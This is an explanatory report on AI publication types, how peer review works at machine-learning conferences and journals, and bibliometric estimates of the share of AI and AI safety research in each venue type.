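# Publication types in AI research: the shares of journal, conference, workshop and preprint papers, and what they mean for the quality of evidence

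## What kinds of AI publication are there, and who checks them?

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers publish in journals, as scientists in other fields do, but they attach more prestige to papers at large annual conferences. They also read preprints, company documents and posts on web forums. These publication types differ mainly in who checks a work before it appears, and how closely. The best-known check is peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper and advise a journal or conference whether to accept it. Anyone summarizing what the field knows has to choose which types to read, and AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, draws on all of them.

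### Six types and their checks

A journal article appears in a periodical whose editors take submissions all year and send them to outside reviewers. A conference paper appears in the proceedings of a meeting, usually yearly, whose organisers set a single deadline and announce all their decisions together. The three best-known conferences in machine learning, the branch of AI behind today's chatbots, are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. A workshop paper is presented at a smaller event on one topic, often a one-day session alongside a conference. The workshop's own organisers choose its papers.

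A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly without waiting for peer review. A journal or conference may accept it later. Most AI preprints are on arXiv, the field's main preprint repository, where moderators check only that a submission is on topic and meets basic standards. A company report is a document that an AI developer publishes itself, such as a "system card" describing the tests its staff ran on a new model. A forum post is an article on a discussion site such as LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where readers criticize it in the comments after publication.

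| Publication type | Who checks it before it appears | What they check | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article | An editor and two or three outside reviewers | Soundness, and at many journals importance | A few months to more than a year |
| Conference paper | Several reviewers and an area chair | Soundness, clarity, significance, originality | About four months |
| Workshop paper | The organisers and reviewers they recruit | Fit with the topic, some quality control | Weeks |
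| Preprint | A repository's moderators | Topic and basic standards | Days |
| Company report | The company's staff, sometimes with outside testers | Whatever the company decides | Up to the company |
| Forum post | Nobody, or the site's moderators | Suitability for the site | Minutes to days |

Whether a paper can move from one type to another depends on whether the venue is archival. The editors of The Alignment Journal, a new journal for research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, define an archival article as the permanent, citable version of record, which cannot also be published in another journal or conference. Journals and the main programmes of conferences are archival. Preprint repositories and most workshops are not, so a paper can appear in both and still go to a conference afterwards. Librarians call research issued outside journals and archival conferences grey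 literature, including preprints, company reports and forum posts.

Publication types are hard to separate when counting papers. In *Beyond Journals*, Tapolcai, Jelasity and colleagues (2026) collected the top conference papers of Hungarian computer scientists and had to filter them by hand, because many authors had listed workshop papers, demonstrations and posters as main conference papers. They could not simply exclude all posters, since at some leading conferences most accepted papers are presented as posters after the same strict review as the few that get a talk. The large computing bibliography dblp stores conferences and workshops in the same way, so a count that relies on it cannot easily separate them.

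### Why computing publishes at conferences

In most sciences, researchers present work in progress at conferences, and the journal article that follows is the real publication. According to a German Research Foundation report cited by Tapolcai and colleagues, computer science is the only field where conference papers play a central role. Guidance for universities from the Computing Research Association (CRA), a North American body, calls peer-reviewed conferences the field's primary venue, "on par with or preferred to journals" (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025, *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers*).

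Kim (2018), in *Author-Based Analysis of Conference versus Journal Publication in Computer Science*, concluded that conferences are the field's main publication channel, but warned that this is no reason to ignore its journals. Computer scientists usually published their first paper at a conference, went on to publish more at conferences than in journals, and had more co-authors on their conference papers.

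The usual justification for publishing at conferences comes from a 1999 CRA memo for tenure committees, *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, by David Patterson, Lawrence Snyder and Jeffrey Ullman. They argued that a conference paper took 7 months to reach print, while a journal article took one to two years. They added that a conference paper received four or five reviews instead of two or three, and that its authors had to present it to their peers. They acknowledged that conferences imposed tight page limits and left little time to polish. Tapolcai and colleagues add that fixed deadlines make the process predictable, and that companies like being able to survey a year's best results in a few days.

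These reasons explain why conferences are useful, but geneticists also work in a young, fast-moving field and have kept their journals. Bouma-Sims (2021) raised this objection in an undergraduate history thesis, *Learning to Drive on the Wrong Side of the Road*, and looked for a better explanation in old proceedings and in interviews with eight American professors who had earned their doctorates in 1980 or 1985. None of the eight mentioned word processing and cheap printing, which one popular account credits with making proceedings easy to distribute in the 1980s. Another account is that the computing boom of the 1980s produced more papers than journals could print. This partly fits the dates, since conference papers overtook journal articles in dblp in 1988, but researchers had been using proceedings for final, permanent publication as early as 1952.

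Bouma-Sims concludes that the preference for conferences is a case of path dependence, meaning that earlier choices closed off later ones. Early computing was a small field with many industrial researchers who cared little about journal credit. Conferences gained standing, and by the time the field grew rapidly, researchers who could publish at good ones had little reason to switch to journals. One interviewee who worked in AI remembered journal papers counting for perhaps twice as much as conference papers at the start of the 1980s, and then losing ground. Eight interviews are too few to settle the matter, but path dependence can explain why the preference outlasted the delays that once justified it, which the 1999 memo cannot.

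### How a conference reviews a paper

NeurIPS 2026 is one example of the process. The rules below come from its *Main Track Handbook* (2026), and most of the dates come from its *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026), which cover a parallel track on the same calendar.

Authors submit anonymised papers with up to nine pages of main text, plus references and appendices. Review is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not learn each other's identities. Reviewers then bid on the papers they want to read, and the organisers use the bids to assign papers. Nobody may handle a paper by a recent co-author, a former supervisor or a colleague from the same institution. Each paper also gets an area chair, a researcher who oversees its reviews and recommends a decision.

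Reviewing ran from 29 May to 25 June. Each reviewer summarises the paper, describes its strengths and weaknesses, and scores its quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4. Reviewers also give an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. A confidence score of 3, "fairly confident", means that the reviewer did not check the mathematics carefully. Reviewers need not read the supplementary material. If reviews are missing, the area chair looks for emergency reviewers, who had a week in July to write their reviews.

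Next, the area chair writes an initial meta-review, a short synthesis of the reviews. NeurIPS introduced this step as a pilot in 2026. *Refining the Review Cycle* (NeurIPS, 2026) explains that authors should know which objections could decide whether their paper is accepted before they respond. Some authors learn that their paper is likely to be accepted, or that it is likely to be rejected unless the reviewers have badly misread it. Most were expected to get a list of specific concerns to resolve, such as a doubtful proof or a missing comparison.

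Authors saw all this on 22 July and had five days to reply, using at most 10,000 characters per review. They could report new results but could not upload a revised paper, and the decision was still based on the original submission. Authors, reviewers and area chair then discussed the paper until 3 August, and the reviewers and area chair continued the discussion without the authors for another week.

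The area chair finally revises the meta-review and recommends acceptance or rejection. The area chair does not have to follow the reviewers' scores, but overruling unanimous reviewers requires a justification as thorough as a full review. A senior area chair, who supervises about ten area chairs, checks that they apply consistent standards and takes difficult cases to the programme chairs, who run the selection. According to NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* page, authors were due to receive decisions on 24 September, just under four months after reviewing began, for a meeting that opens in Sydney on 6 December. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers without the reviewers' names.

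### Where the journals fit

Two journals matter most to machine learning researchers. The older is the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). According to JMLR's *Information for Authors*, the editor-in-chief screens each submission and passes the suitable ones to an action editor, who acts much like an area chair. The action editor picks three reviewers and then accepts or rejects the paper. A paper can run to 35 pages before its length slows the review, which leaves room for full proofs and experiments that a nine-page conference text has to put in an appendix.

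*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), launched in 2022, follows conference practice more closely. Its review is double-blind and takes place on OpenReview, which NeurIPS also uses, and the public can read the paper and the reviews there. Authors may revise the paper itself during the discussion. TMLR differs most from conferences in its standard for acceptance. Its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* set two criteria: clear and convincing evidence must support the claims, and at least some of the journal's readers would want to know the findings. A paper that meets both should be accepted even if its contribution is modest, whereas NeurIPS reviewers have to score significance and originality.

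Journals have traditionally reviewed papers more slowly and closely than conferences. Halpern and Parkes (2011), in *Communications of the ACM*, noted that journal papers go through several rounds of revision and that conference reviewers rarely check proofs as thoroughly as journal reviewers do. In machine learning, journal review no longer has to take longer. JMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions* put the average time to a decision at around 3 months. For TMLR, Robertson (2026), in *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?*, found a median of 45 days between the third review and the decision across 4,865 decided submissions. That is longer than TMLR's five-week target and doesn't include the wait for three reviews, but conference authors wait about as long and can submit only once a year.

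Fortnow (2009), in *Communications of the ACM*, argued that the web had made it less important how quickly a paper gets into print. He wanted conferences to accept every reasonable paper for presentation and leave journals to certify quality. In 2025 the Computing Research Association's guidance still put conferences first, which is consistent with path dependence.

### The life of one paper

Suppose a research group finds that a common way of training chatbots makes them worse at admitting mistakes. In February it posts the paper on arXiv as a preprint. In April it presents a short version at a workshop, so the work is now both a preprint and a workshop paper. Because the workshop is non-archival, the group can still publish the work elsewhere.

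In May the group submits an anonymous version to NeurIPS. The preprint can stay online as long as it is not labelled as under review at NeurIPS, and reviewers must not search for it. During the review, the group may not submit the paper to another archival venue. In September NeurIPS rejects it. The group has two weeks to decide whether to make the rejected version public on OpenReview, where it would be labelled "rejected" and would not count as a NeurIPS publication.

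They add an experiment that a reviewer asked for and submit the paper to the next large conference, which accepts it the following spring, so it is now a conference paper. The arXiv copy remains online, and it lacks the new experiment unless they replace it.

A journal version may follow a conference paper. JMLR considers extended conference papers if they go much deeper, for instance with new theoretical results or an entirely new application. Adding the proofs that the conference paper left out is not enough. The Alignment Journal has adopted the same rule and also requires every submission to be available as a preprint. TMLR refuses expanded conference papers.

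Researchers can also publish in a journal first and then present the article at a conference. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Journal Track* (2026) lists 88 journal articles for presentation at this year's meeting, with 64 from TMLR, 16 from JMLR and 8 from the *Annals of Statistics*. The track, which NeurIPS shares with ICML and ICLR, excludes journal papers that extend the authors' own conference paper, so researchers can't use it to present the same line of work twice.

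"Preprint" therefore describes a paper's status at a given time. Somebody classifying the chatbot paper in March of its first year would call it only a preprint. Two years later, they might find a preprint, a workshop paper, a conference paper and a journal article, and would have to decide whether to count them as one work or four.

### Two biases with similar names

In this report, "publication-type bias" means the error that arises when the publication types a literature review covers differ systematically from those it leaves out. It is not a standard statistical term. The 1999 CRA memo suggests how this bias can occur. Theorists in computing had long extended their conference papers for journals, while experimentalists preferred to publish only at conferences. A literature review from that period that covered only journals would have made the field look more theoretical than it was,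 even if it described every article correctly.

Publication bias means that positive or striking results are published more often than null results, in which the expected effect did not appear. Suppose ten groups test the same method for making chatbots refuse dangerous requests. Two see an improvement and write papers, while the other eight see none and move on. Searching more publication types would not help, because a reader who went through every journal, conference and repository would still find only the two successes.

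Some venues encourage researchers to submit the missing results. NeurIPS let authors label 2026 submissions "Negative Results", though it told them to expect a high bar, and the editors of The Alignment Journal want more such papers than they get. The two biases can also overlap. If the eight disappointed groups had written short forum posts, a search limited to journals and conferences would miss all eight, but this time a wider search would find them.

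## What share of AI papers is journal, conference or preprint?

About half of the AI papers of 2024 were journal articles, a quarter were conference papers, and most of the rest were preprints with no recorded journal or conference version. These shares are calculated from the counts in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the latest edition of a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The percentages in the survey's text are different, and the computing bibliography dblp holds more conference papers than journal articles, so the shares depend a good deal on the source and its counting rules.

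### The AI Index figures for 2024

Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 English-language AI publications in computer science in 2024, up from about 102,000 in 2013. One of its charts breaks them down by venue. The percentages below are calculated from that chart's counts, first as shares of all categories combined and then with preprint repositories excluded.

| Type | Publications, 2024 | Share of all | Share without repositories |
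|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | 124,000 | 47.0% | 61.6% |
| Repository | 62,520 | 23.7% | – |
| Conference | 62,030 | 23.5% | 30.8% |
| Book | 13,040 | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Other | 1,540 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Dissertation | 760 | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Sum | 263,890 | 100% | 201,370 publications |

In the text beside the chart, Stanford HAI puts journals at 62.8% and conferences at 23.8%, down from 36.6% in 2013. These cannot both be shares of the same total, because the chart has two journal articles for every conference paper, and 62.8 is 2.6 times 23.8. The conference figure is close to conferences' share of all papers in the table, while the journal figure is close to journals' share when repositories are excluded. Together, the two figures would leave only 13.4% for preprints, books and everything else, although preprints alone make up 23.7%.

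Perhaps someone left out repositories when calculating the journal share but included them for the conference share. Even that doesn't fully explain the figures, because no combination of the chart's categories gives exactly 62.8% or 23.8%. The categories also add up to 6,000 more than Stanford HAI's stated total of 257,890 publications. The methods appendix describes how Stanford HAI sorted papers into types but not how it calculated the shares. The previous edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), has nearly the same appendix and doesn't explain the calculation either.

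The denominator also changes in the AI Index's figures on research topics. The 2025 edition put machine learning at 75.7% of AI publications in 2023, and the 2026 edition put it at 37% in 2024, even though the number of machine learning papers rose from 183,780 to 195,890. The 2025 figure is a share of papers, while the 2026 figure is a share of the 529,160 topic labels assigned to papers, and one paper can carry several labels. The AI Index's counts are therefore safer to quote than its percentages.

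### An eleven-point drop in one year

In the 2025 edition, conferences accounted for 34.3% of AI publications in 2023 and journals for 41.8%. For 2024, the chart implies 23.5% for conferences and 47.0% for journals. By these figures, the conference share fell by about two percentage points in the ten years to 2023, then by about eleven in a single year. The number of conference papers fell from about 83,000 to 62,000. This drop is puzzling because researchers do not seem to have abandoned conferences, since total attendance at the 16 that Stanford HAI tracks rose in 2024.

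Stanford HAI warns that its latest figures may reflect a delay in recording venues. An arXiv paper counts as a preprint until the database records its conference version. The effect could be large. The conference share would return to 34.3% if 28,500 of the 62,520 repository papers turned out to be conference papers.

But delay cannot be the whole explanation. The 2025 edition stopped at 2023 for the same reason, so it gave databases about as much time to catch up as the 2026 edition did. Delay should also have reduced the share of journal papers, but that share rose.

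A change in the underlying database would better explain the drop. Between the two editions, the share of papers with no known country rose from 20.7% to 39.3%, which Stanford HAI attributes to changes in how completely the database records facts about each paper. Journals gained roughly 22,500 papers from one year to the next, while conferences lost about 21,200. Relabelling conference papers as journal articles would produce that pattern, though neither edition mentions this. Until someone explains the drop, it is weak evidence that AI researchers are moving from conferences to journals.

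### How a paper gets its label

The AI Index takes its papers from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of more than 320 million scholarly works. According to its *Works Overview*, OpenAlex tries to combine copies of the same paper into one work, such as an arXiv preprint, the published article and a manuscript on a university's website. It joins copies that share an identifier, such as a DOI, the permanent code that publishers give to articles, and compares titles and author names for the rest. A copy it can't match becomes a separate work.

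According to OpenAlex's *Work types*, every work has exactly one type, and a preprint is an article whose primary location is a preprint repository. If OpenAlex matched all four versions of the imaginary chatbot paper from the previous section, it would count them as a single work that is not a preprint.

The 62,520 repository papers are therefore only those whose main version in the database is the repository one, not all the AI papers posted on arXiv in 2024. A paper that is both on arXiv and in the NeurIPS proceedings should be in the conference row, so the share of AI papers with a preprint is far higher than 23.7%.

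Stanford HAI also assigns each paper to the year of its most recent version. If a group posts a preprint in 2023 and presents it at a conference in 2024, the paper counts as a 2024 conference paper and drops out of the 2023 count. The preprint share for a given year should therefore shrink over time.

OpenAlex's labels have been unreliable, especially for conference papers. Portenoy (2023) announced in *Upcoming changes to Work types and Source types* that the catalogue had merged journal articles, proceedings articles and posted content, which includes preprints, into a single type, "article". Stanford HAI found that OpenAlex's type fields sometimes contradicted one another, so it looked papers up in dblp, first by DOI and then by title and year.

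OpenAlex has since changed how it assigns publication types. Rohan Mantena, an engineer there, reports that a new classifier changed the type of 49.6 million works, about a tenth of the catalogue. The number of conference papers rose from 2.8 million to 18.2 million, while preprints fell from 10.1 million to 9.3 million. To test the classifier, the team had three language models label 1,000 works and took the majority answer as correct. By that standard, the old types were right 69% of the time and the new ones 78%.

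The new classifier still labels a record "article" when it holds no useful evidence, so many of the remaining errors will be other kinds of work labelled as journal articles. These figures cover every field, but Stanford HAI's use of dblp will have corrected many labels in computing. Papers that dblp does not list presumably kept their OpenAlex labels.

If authors change a paper's title before publication and the preprint and published version share no identifier, OpenAlex may fail to match them and count the paper twice, once as a preprint and once as a conference paper or journal article.

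The shares also depend on which papers are counted. Stanford HAI starts with works that OpenAlex files under computer science, then uses a program to compare their titles and abstracts with a list of computing topics, 2,369 of them within AI. It notes that this misses AI research filed under other fields, such as the social sciences. Most other sciences publish mainly in journals, so including that research would probably raise the journal share. The restriction to English excludes more papers, and the figures don't show how those would divide between journals and conferences.

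### Counts from dblp and CSET

The appendix to the AI Index also lists dblp's own holdings as 3.6 million conference papers and 3 million journal articles. Conference papers make up 55% of that combined total, compared with 33% of the two types in the AI Index for 2024.

The comparison is rough because dblp's total covers all of computing, in every year since the field began, and groups workshop papers with conference papers. But dblp's staff choose which venues to index, while OpenAlex takes in records from many sources with little selection. A count based on OpenAlex can therefore include many journals that computer scientists rarely read. That probably makes dblp the better guide to where established AI researchers publish.

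Researchers who count papers with dblp usually leave out preprints, so their counts miss work that never reaches a venue. In *Behind the Paper Explosion*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied the growth of computer science using three sources and defined a paper differently in each. From dblp, they counted journal articles and conference papers but not preprints. From arXiv, they counted every preprint with a computer science label once, however many versions it had, and dated it by the first version. For the ICLR conference, they counted every submission, accepted or not.

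So one paper could appear in all three counts, under different years. Li and colleagues published in 2026, but they ended their dblp series at 2023 because dblp was still adding recent papers.

Another widely used count comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents CSET's series as one total for journal articles, conference papers, working papers and preprints, so it can't be used to check the AI Index's shares.

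CSET's rules differ from Stanford HAI's in several ways. CSET identifies AI papers with machine learning models trained on arXiv subject tags, and applies them beyond computer science. The models need a title or abstract in English, but the full text can be in another language. Many Chinese journals are missing from the underlying sources.

CSET counts a paper once for each country with an author on it. Our World in Data calculates its world total from those country figures, so it seems to count a paper with American and Japanese authors twice. The description of what is counted has also changed between releases. Six months earlier, Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025) included books and theses and described the data as covering publications in English and Chinese.

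### How many preprints reach a journal or conference

The share of papers that are preprints today is a poor guide to how many will remain preprints. The usual source on this, *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2023), traced 141,961 computer science preprints posted on arXiv between 2008 and 2017. Writers cite it for two different figures for the share later published, 66% and 77%. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (2026), a paper on the ethics of studying arXiv, uses 77%.

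Changed titles account for the gap. Lin and colleagues searched in three steps:

1. For 28.7% of the preprints, arXiv's own records already gave a DOI or named the venue.
2. For another 37.0%, a search of dblp and Crossref, the main registry of DOIs, turned up a publication with the same title and the same first author. That brought the total to 65.7%.
3. For the remainder, they trained a language model to recognise when two different titles belonged to the same paper. It matched a further 11.4%, for a total of 77.1%.

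The third step is less certain than the first two because the method was right only 78% of the time on test pairs. The older technique, comparing the wording of titles, was right half the time. A method like this is needed because authors freely change their titles. One medical-imaging preprint went through four versions with four titles. The 66% figure covers only papers that kept their titles, so 77% is the better estimate of how many appeared somewhere.

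Even the better estimate may not be reliable for AI today. Lin and colleagues counted everything on arXiv as a preprint, including copies uploaded after publication, which raises the rate. They also counted publication in any formal outlet. Nearly half of the published papers were in journals, about a third at conferences and a tenth in books.

The rate fell over the ten years, as annual postings rose from under 5,000 to over 30,000. Since then, arXiv has grown a great deal and its contents have changed. In the sample, papers on information theory, the mathematics of sending and storing data, outnumbered machine learning papers by more than two to one.

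Miura and Sakata (2026), in *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals*, give a newer estimate for arXiv as a whole. They found that 69.6% of preprints posted up to the end of 2022 had later appeared in a journal. ArXiv's own records had suggested 46.5%, and they found the rest by matching titles and first authors. This confirms that relying on arXiv's records alone badly underestimates how many preprints appear elsewhere. The 69.6% is not an updated figure for computer science, because arXiv also holds many physics and mathematics preprints, and the measure leaves out conference papers, which are common in computing.

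Most preprints that are later published do not appear at a leading venue. *TopVenues*, a 2026 study of computer security research, found that 330 (6.4%) of 5,185 arXiv preprints from 2023 later appeared at one of the field's four top conferences. It also found that 29.2% of the 2,537 papers at those conferences in 2024 and 2025 had a matching preprint. Security is only one part of computing, and the matching again depended on titles. But a preprint counted as "later published" may have passed anything from a strict review to a very light one.

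Lin and colleagues' 77% applies to all preprints, but many of the 2024 preprints that reached a venue quickly had already moved to the AI Index's journal and conference rows. The 62,520 papers still in the repository row therefore probably have worse prospects, and 77% of them, or about 48,000, is likely too high an estimate of how many will reach a venue.

### The most-read papers

Each of these counts gives every paper the same weight, no matter how often it has been cited. In Lin and colleagues' sample, the median published preprint had 10 citations, while the median unpublished one had 1, and 37% of the unpublished ones had none. Yet a paper on ADADELTA, a method for adjusting how fast a neural network learns, had more than 3,000 citations even though it never went beyond arXiv.

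Company documents are another example. The 2025 AI Index names OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and Meta's on Llama 2 among the most-cited AI publications of 2023. Companies contributed to only 11.5% of AI publications in 2024, excluding papers with no known affiliation, but they built 87 of the 95 notable AI models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025. Readers who want to know how the most capable systems behave depend on a small number of documents from a few companies, out of roughly a quarter of a million papers.

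Heavily cited papers also come from different countries than AI papers in general. American authors appear on 7.3% of AI publications from 2024 and on 46 of the 100 most-cited ones. Missing affiliations distort the first figure, but hardly enough to explain the gap.

The top 100 papers are about 0.04% of the total, so if all of them had been journal articles and became preprints, the repository share would still round to 23.7%. Stanford HAI breaks its top 100 down by country, sector and organisation, but not by publication type. The overall shares can't show how either the top 100 or AI safety research divides between the types.

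## How much AI safety research appears in peer-reviewed venues?

Nobody appears to have published a direct estimate of how much AI safety research passes peer review, and the closest figures cover narrower collections. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, and 63% were journal or conference papers. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) found that 58% of citations to research articles in public comments on AI regulation were to peer-reviewed work. Neither figure counts forum posts, so the share for safety research as a whole is probably lower.

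There is much better data on a different quantity, the share of papers at the big conferences that are about safety.

### Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS

A tracker released in 2026 covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to put it into one of four classes: AI safety; ethics and fairness; general capabilities; or truthfulness, reliability and explainability. It classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

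| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The share of papers on safety grew about 25-fold, nearly tripling between 2023 and 2024. The number of safety papers grew more than 100-fold, because the conferences also more than quadrupled in size. The three conferences have similar safety shares, so the missing NeurIPS papers are unlikely to change the 2026 figure much.

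The 8.3% means that about one accepted paper in twelve was about safety. It doesn't measure what share of all safety papers these conferences accepted. If safety researchers wrote 2,000 papers in a year and the conferences accepted 1,000 of them, half of the field's output would have passed peer review there. If the researchers wrote 10,000 and the conferences still accepted 1,000, the figure would be a tenth, but safety's share of the conferences' papers would be the same.

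Most of the new papers come from researchers outside the organisations that specialise in safety, so the growth is also poor evidence that established safety researchers are moving from forums to conferences. The tracker's makers searched the papers' affiliations and acknowledgements for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found a link in 5 of 9 safety papers from 2019, and in 150 of the 954 from 2026 whose full text they could retrieve. They estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, far too few to explain the change.

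### Which safety topics reach the conferences

The model also gave each safety paper one of 17 topics.

| Topic | What it studies | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How a model works internally | 657 |
| Alignment training | Training models to behave as intended | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Resisting inputs designed to cause errors | 298 |
| Red-teaming | Attacking a model to find its weaknesses | 286 |
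| Safeguards | Filters and other protections against misuse | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising work that people struggle to check | 164 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Testing for skills such as hacking | 55 |
| Monitoring | Watching models for harmful behaviour | 53 |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks when several AI systems interact | 45 |
| Scheming and deception | Models that mislead people | 34 |
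| Agent foundations | The theory of goal-directed systems | 27 |
| Policy and governance | Rules for developing and using AI | 26 |
| Control | Limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do | 9 |
| Strategy and forecasting | How AI may develop and how to prepare | 8 |
| Model organisms | Models given a flaw on purpose, for study | 5 |
| Biorisk | Help with biological weapons | 3 |
| AI welfare | Whether AI systems' interests matter morally | 2 |

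The four largest topics make up 73% of the total. Adversarial robustness led from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

The numbers at the bottom could be small even if many people work on those subjects, because the tracker omits workshop papers, preprints, reports and forum posts, where its makers believe a large part of safety research appears. The one-topic rule may also lower some counts, since a paper on controlling a model by monitoring it could fall under either heading but is counted under only one.

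Another limit is that the model read only titles and abstracts. Its makers also acknowledge that the line between safety and neighbouring subjects such as explainability is fuzzy. The tracker leaves out much peer-reviewed work, including everything in journals and at other conferences.

### How much depends on the definition

A second count suggests that the tracker misses many safety papers by covering only three conferences. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, including the tracker's three and others on language processing and AI ethics. Safety's share rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, close to the tracker's result. For 2025, Silva found 1,282 safety papers, while the tracker found 744. If both models classified safety papers by the same standard, roughly two in five of that year's safety papers at the ten conferences appeared outside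 the tracker's three.

The topics also match. Interpretability led with 761 papers, while control had 2, model organisms 3 and AI welfare 1. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Silva used similar classes and newer models from the same DeepSeek family, which could make the same mistakes as the tracker.

Silva checked the labels against those from Gemma 4, a model from a different family. The two sets of labels agreed for 98% of papers on whether to keep them as safety or ethics research. They agreed for only 85% on whether that concern was central enough for the paper to stay in the study, and much of that agreement could have been due to chance. Errors in this second judgment would change the exact totals more than the upward trend.

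Changing the definition has a far larger effect. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 at 12 conferences. By their keywords, 2,874 of the 6,442 were purely about safety. They left out preprints, partly to avoid counting the same paper twice.

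Roytburg and Miller's safety papers make up 2.8% of their starting set, and Silva's make up 3.1% of a similar one, but the two sets of safety papers are largely different. Silva matched 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, and only 27.3% of these met a narrower definition centred on misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems. Another 31.0% were about reliability, and 32.1% were general machine learning. Roytburg and Miller had counted work on robustness and uncertainty as safety, and some of their papers used safety terms in another sense.

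Even among papers of the same publication type, two reasonable definitions of AI safety research classify most of the papers differently. Anyone estimating the peer-reviewed share would first have to choose a definition, then apply it to preprints, reports and posts as well as conference papers.

### Counts that separate publication types

Three studies break down the AI safety literature they cover by publication type. The oldest, *AI safety* by Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), is a bibliometric study, meaning a statistical analysis of publications. Nearly half of the documents it analyzed were conference papers, and about 40% were journal articles. *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, by Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), reports a somewhat larger share of conference papers. Only the third study, Lee and colleagues' review, has a separate figure for preprints.

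| Study | Literature | Journal | Conference | Preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues | Safety, ethics, fairness and privacy, 1985–2019 | 39.9% | 47.7% | No category |
| Azmi and colleagues | 608 records using the terms "AI safety" or "safe AI", 1995 to June 2025 | 31.3% | 52.1% | No category |
| Lee and colleagues | 112 studies on AI safety cases, up to August 2025 | 35.7% | 27.7% | 31.3% |

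Juric and colleagues searched Scopus, a commercial index of scholarly publications, along with Web of Science and Google Scholar. They adjusted their queries on Scopus until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant, then used the same queries on the other two. This favoured the kinds of work that Scopus indexes. They warned that a considerable amount of interesting safety research appeared only in preprints, blog posts and blog comments. Their percentages add up to 101%, so the decimals are not very reliable.

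They defined AI safety broadly. The journals with the most technical articles were *Expert Systems with Applications*, *IEEE Access* and *Neurocomputing*, and common keywords included decision trees, fuzzy systems and genetic algorithms. Much of this work is ordinary machine learning research that happens to deal with robustness or explanation, and few people who worry about losing control of advanced AI would call it their field.

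Azmi and colleagues also used Scopus but searched for just two phrases, which made the search precise but the sample small. It returned 608 records over thirty years, including 17 from the NeurIPS proceedings. By contrast, the tracker's model found 370 safety papers at three conferences in 2024 alone. Many papers on interpretability evidently don't contain the words "AI safety".

The conference share in this study also depends on whether records are counted by document type or source type. Conference papers make up 52.1% of the records, but only 42.9% of the records come from sources classed as conference proceedings, because Scopus files some proceedings under book series. The conference papers include some workshop papers, since 31 records come from CEUR-WS, a publisher of workshop proceedings.

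Lee and colleagues looked at a much narrower subject, safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long written them, and AI researchers have recently taken up the idea.

The search had several stages:

1. A query in four digital libraries returned 1,235 papers, of which 41 survived screening.
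2. Starting from nine well-chosen papers and following citations, a method called snowballing, produced another 807 candidates and 36 survivors.
3. Following the reference lists of the 41 library papers produced 1,070 more candidates and 46 survivors.
4. A quality score removed 11 of the resulting 123 papers, leaving 112.

Two-thirds of the shortlist came from following citations. This probably raised the preprint count, because researchers cite preprints freely and a library query can miss them. But Lee and colleagues limited unreviewed research by excluding grey literature and workshop articles, though they let arXiv preprints in, and by considering the venue in their quality score. They also dropped any conference paper that had an extended journal version, which shifts the balance towards journals.

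The 63% could easily have been higher or lower under different rules. It is still the most useful of the three results for judging how much safety research is peer-reviewed, because the other two breakdowns could not have shown a large preprint literature even if one existed.

*Honest Brokers* counts citations in comments sent to regulators about AI regulation, rather than searching the literature. Of 4,451 citations to research articles, 1,867 (41.9%) were to papers that were still preprints when the comment was submitted. The comments cited 921 different preprints, of which 401 (43.5%) later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. That share should rise, since many of the preprints were recent. Because the comments concern AI regulation rather than safety, and commenters cite what helps their case, the study is a better measure of the research that reaches regulators than of the research that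 researchers produce.

### Two attempts to cover the whole field

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of the Georgetown research centre CSET, has tried to count safety research across the scholarly literature. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety-related articles released between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. Annual output grew by 312% over the period. The count covers only articles with English titles and abstracts, and the data stop before the sharpest growth at the conferences.

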